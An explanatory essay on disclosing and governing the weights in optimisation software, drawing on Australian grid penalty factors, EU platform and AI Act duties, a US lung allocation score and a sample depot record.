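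Adding a factor can take months. AEMO needed one for a new service that steadies the grid's frequency within a second. It published its proposal in November 2022, invited comments twice and issued its final reports in June 2023. It had proposed a factor of 9, and the 2024 schedule contains a 9. The consultation also covered other changes, so adding the factor alone might have taken less than seven months.

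AEMO announced other changes only three days before they took effect, in a notice issued on 16 September 2025 and reproduced in *Update to Constraint Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors* (McArdle, 2025). AEMO set a factor of 3 for a new limit that deals with very low demand on the grid. It also announced new factors for certain limits on a plant's energy output but didn't give the numbers.

Western Australia has a separate market, where AEMO can change a penalty immediately if the safety or reliability of the grid requires it. AEMO must then publish the change and the reason, and propose a formal amendment if the problem isn't temporary. AEMO's *Urgent Changes to the Dispatch Algorithm* lists three such changes to penalties within five weeks:

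- On 30 October 2025, AEMO changed six penalties because the software was breaking safety limits that it should have kept.
- On 5 November, it changed three others because the software was switching off plants that should have stayed on at minimum output.
- On 4 December, it restored four of the first six and adjusted two of the November penalties again, after finding more cases of plants switching off wrongly.

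The first change may have contributed to the later problems, since raising some penalties lowers the relative priority of all the others. The log doesn't confirm this, and it lists the penalties without their old and new values. But its dates and reasons give an engineer grounds to suspect a link, which a settings file with only the latest values would not.

AEMO also counts how often the software breaks a limit in Western Australia. Its *WEM Relaxed Constraints* (2025) records 8,954 cases in the first quarter of 2025, although 69 percent of the five-minute intervals had none. Nearly nine-tenths of the cases involved limits on how quickly a plant can increase its output. These cases rose from 190 in January to 4,990 in March, and the report does not explain why. Reviewers can use such counts to decide where to look, but cannot tell from them what went wrong.

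Australia is still extending these duties. Its electricity dispatch software sometimes reduces the output of the largest plant because that is cheaper than buying enough reserve to cover the plant's sudden failure. In August 2026 the Australian Energy Market Commission, which sets the market's rules, made this established practice a formal obligation. Its *Improving contingency FCAS arrangements* (2026) also requires the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) to explain its method in published guidelines.

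### What European employers must disclose

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as food delivery firms. They must tell workers the main parameters their automated decision systems use, the "relative importance" of each, and how a worker's own data or behaviour affects the decisions. They must provide this information by a worker's first working day and before any change that affects working conditions. At least every two years, they must also evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there is hardly any experience with it yet.

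A company could state the relative importance of its parameters accurately and still tell a courier very little. Suppose it offers each order to the courier with the highest value of

0.7 × closeness to the restaurant + 0.3 × share of past offers accepted,

with both measured from 0 to 1. Acceptance seems to count for almost a third. But if all the couriers accept between 95 and 99 percent of offers, acceptance can change the score by at most 0.012, while closeness can change it by up to 0.7. It would be more useful to tell couriers how much closer they must be to make up for refusing one offer in ten. In this formula, that is 0.03 / 0.7, or about 4 percent of the closeness scale.

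The EU's AI Act (2024/1689) also applies to other employers. Its high-risk category includes AI that allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, and AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water. The provider's technical documentation, which is for the authorities and not the public, must state what the system is designed to optimise for and how relevant the different parameters are. The system must also log events automatically and allow effective human oversight, and the Act specifically mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An employer that uses such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs under its control for at least six months and inform the workers affected.

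These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. They may not cover many of the optimisers described earlier anyway, because Commission guidelines from February 2025 place some established methods of mathematical optimisation outside the Act's definition of AI. A depot's route planner could therefore fall outside the Act even if a learned controller with the same goals were covered.

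### A score for donor lungs

On 9 March 2023 the US organ transplant network began ranking lung patients by a weighted sum. Medical urgency and expected survival after the transplant each received 25 percent of the weight. Another 25 percent was for access, mainly for children, and 10 percent was for the efficiency of getting the organ to the patient. The remaining 15 percent went to biological traits that make it hard to find a donor, including 5 percent for blood type.

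Patients with blood group O can receive lungs only from group O donors, but group O lungs can go to patients with any blood group. The previous system gave priority to patients whose blood group matched the donor's, which kept many group O lungs for group O patients. The new score replaced that priority with points, which turned out to be too few. Monitoring showed that group O patients were receiving transplants at a lower rate, and on 27 September 2023 the network changed the points for blood group in their favour.

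The correction took less than seven months, whereas MISO kept its value of lost load for 18 years. The problem was easier to find because the network records every transplant and compares results between groups of patients. Publishing the weights would not have been enough to reveal it, since a weight of 5 percent for blood group is not obviously too high or too low.

### A record for the depot

An operator could keep similar information on one page, as in the example below for the depot's CO2 goal and its fairness term for shift lengths. The entries are invented but follow from the earlier examples.

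| | CO2 | Even shift lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Measure in the formula | Tonnes per day, estimated from distance | Hours between the longest and shortest shift |
| Exchange rate | 80 euros per tonne | 1 euro per hour |
| Range that gives the same plan | 75 to 350 euros | 0 to at least 1.33 euros |
| Origin | Planner's trials (60 and 70 euros gave Plan A) | Vendor's default |
| Owner | Operations manager | Staff manager |
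| Date set | 12 January 2026 | 12 January 2026 |
| Next review | January 2027, or when costs have risen 5 percent | January 2027, or after a complaint from staff |
| Measured outcome | Plan B saves 0.3 tonnes compared with Plan A, not 0.8 | Gap of four hours on most days |
| Relaxations and overrides | Plan A used 3–5 March because only three vans were available | None |

The range for shift lengths includes zero, so the fairness term has no influence on the plan. The staff manager can see this without knowing how the software works. For CO2, a review when costs have risen 5 percent gives the operations manager some warning, because the optimiser would switch to Plan A at 6.7 percent.

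The measured CO2 saving is only 0.3 tonnes, so the depot is paying 200 euros per tonne avoided. If an engineer corrects the emissions estimate but leaves the weight at 80, the optimiser will switch to Plan A and the depot will emit more. Before anyone corrects the estimate, the operations manager therefore has to decide whether avoiding a tonne is worth 200 euros.

The record should keep the old value whenever a weight changes, along with the reason for the change, as in AEMO's schedule. An override needs an end date or a condition for ending it. Otherwise the depot might still be using Plan A in June because nobody noticed that the fourth van was back.

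The list of goals should come from what the depot has promised its staff, customers and neighbours, not from the settings file. If the depot has told its neighbours that it won't load vans before 7 am and the formula contains no such rule, the record will list that goal with no weight beside it. A list copied from the software would omit the goal.

### Gaming and trade secrets

People may exploit a weight once they know it. Suppose only one generator can relieve an overloaded line, and each megawatt it produces takes one megawatt off the line. If the penalty is 2,000 dollars per megawatt over the limit, the generator's owner knows that the software will schedule its power at almost 2,000 dollars extra per megawatt rather than let the line exceed its limit. Grid operators therefore have rules that restrict such owners' offers.

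The proceedings on Order No. 844 provide some evidence about this risk. The operators of the New York and New England markets said they might need new rules against anti-competitive behaviour if they had to report which power stations their staff had ordered to start. Nobody objected to publishing the penalties. That is mildly reassuring, although many supporters were companies that wanted the information for their own trading.

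The risk also depends on what people can change. Patients can't choose their blood group. A haulier who learns that the depot values CO2 at 80 euros per tonne can benefit only by emitting less if someone measures the emissions properly, but if it reports its own emissions, it could under-report them. A courier who learns that refusing orders lowers the score may accept a dangerous trip in bad weather. In these cases, a better measure would help more than keeping the weight secret, because people who deal with the system every day can often guess what it rewards.

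Companies have a stronger argument against disclosure when a weight reveals their costs. Competitors can infer something about what a minute of flight costs an airline from its cost index, and they may be able to infer something about the terms of a delivery firm's contracts from its penalty for lateness. Order No. 844 dealt with sensitive data by delaying and grouping it. Operators publish payments to individual power stations up to 90 days after the end of the month, instead of the 20 days first proposed. When their staff order a power station to start, they report it within 30 days of the end of the month, instead of within four hours. They may also merge areas with fewer than four power stations.

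Merging areas in a report doesn't always keep a company's payments private. MISO pointed out that if two areas with one owner each are merged, either owner can subtract its own payments from the total to work out the other's. FERC let MISO report on larger areas instead.

Disclosure is easier in power markets than in delivery, because a grid operator has no direct competitor in its own region and a delivery company does. A delivery company could give the full record to an auditor or to workers' representatives, and publish only the measured outcomes and a minimum exchange rate. For example, the depot could state that it pays at least 75 euros to avoid a tonne of CO2, without revealing the exact weight it uses or what its routes cost.

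### Flexibility and readers

Published rules can also make it harder to respond to an emergency. The New England operator wanted tariffs to leave staff free to change penalties in real time, and FERC allowed this as long as the tariff described the procedure. That procedure can still be too narrow. Kenney and Shah (2022) told a committee of PJM's members that PJM had limited ability to change the default penalty while a long-term line upgrade was under way, as on the Northern Neck. Western Australia's approach seems better suited to a depot. Staff there can act at once, but they have to record the reason and start a formal change if the problem lasts.

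The objection that nobody will read the records has some support. MISO's outdated value was public for years. In the AEMO schedule, the notes on two limits give the factor for a related limit as 20, but the same document lists the current factors as 26 and 35. The notes appear to be left over from an earlier version. McArdle, who runs a website for people who follow the Australian market closely, apologised to readers that his article about the new factors might seem "pretty cryptic".

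SPP's review also appears inconsistent. A summary table shows that the software relaxed the requirement for fast reserves 402 times in the year to June 2024 and 628 times in the calendar year 2024. SPP later writes that reserve shortages in these two periods showed little variation. The table and text may count different things, but a reader can't tell. Outsiders may have had little chance to ask, because SPP marked the document "SPP Internal Only", although the trade news service RTO Insider has a copy online.

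Some people read such records, usually because they have money at stake or because it is their job. XO Energy tracked PJM's penalties through the prices they produced, another trading firm went to court over the Northern Neck suspension, and independent monitors regularly challenge the operators' settings. Few people have a similar incentive to check a depot's CO2 weight or the fairness of a rota. The Platform Work Directive partly addresses this by letting workers' representatives call in an expert, whom the company must pay for if it has more than 250 workers in the country. A smaller operator could ask someone other than the weight's owner to check the record once a year and rerun the optimiser on a few days' data, removing each goal in turn.
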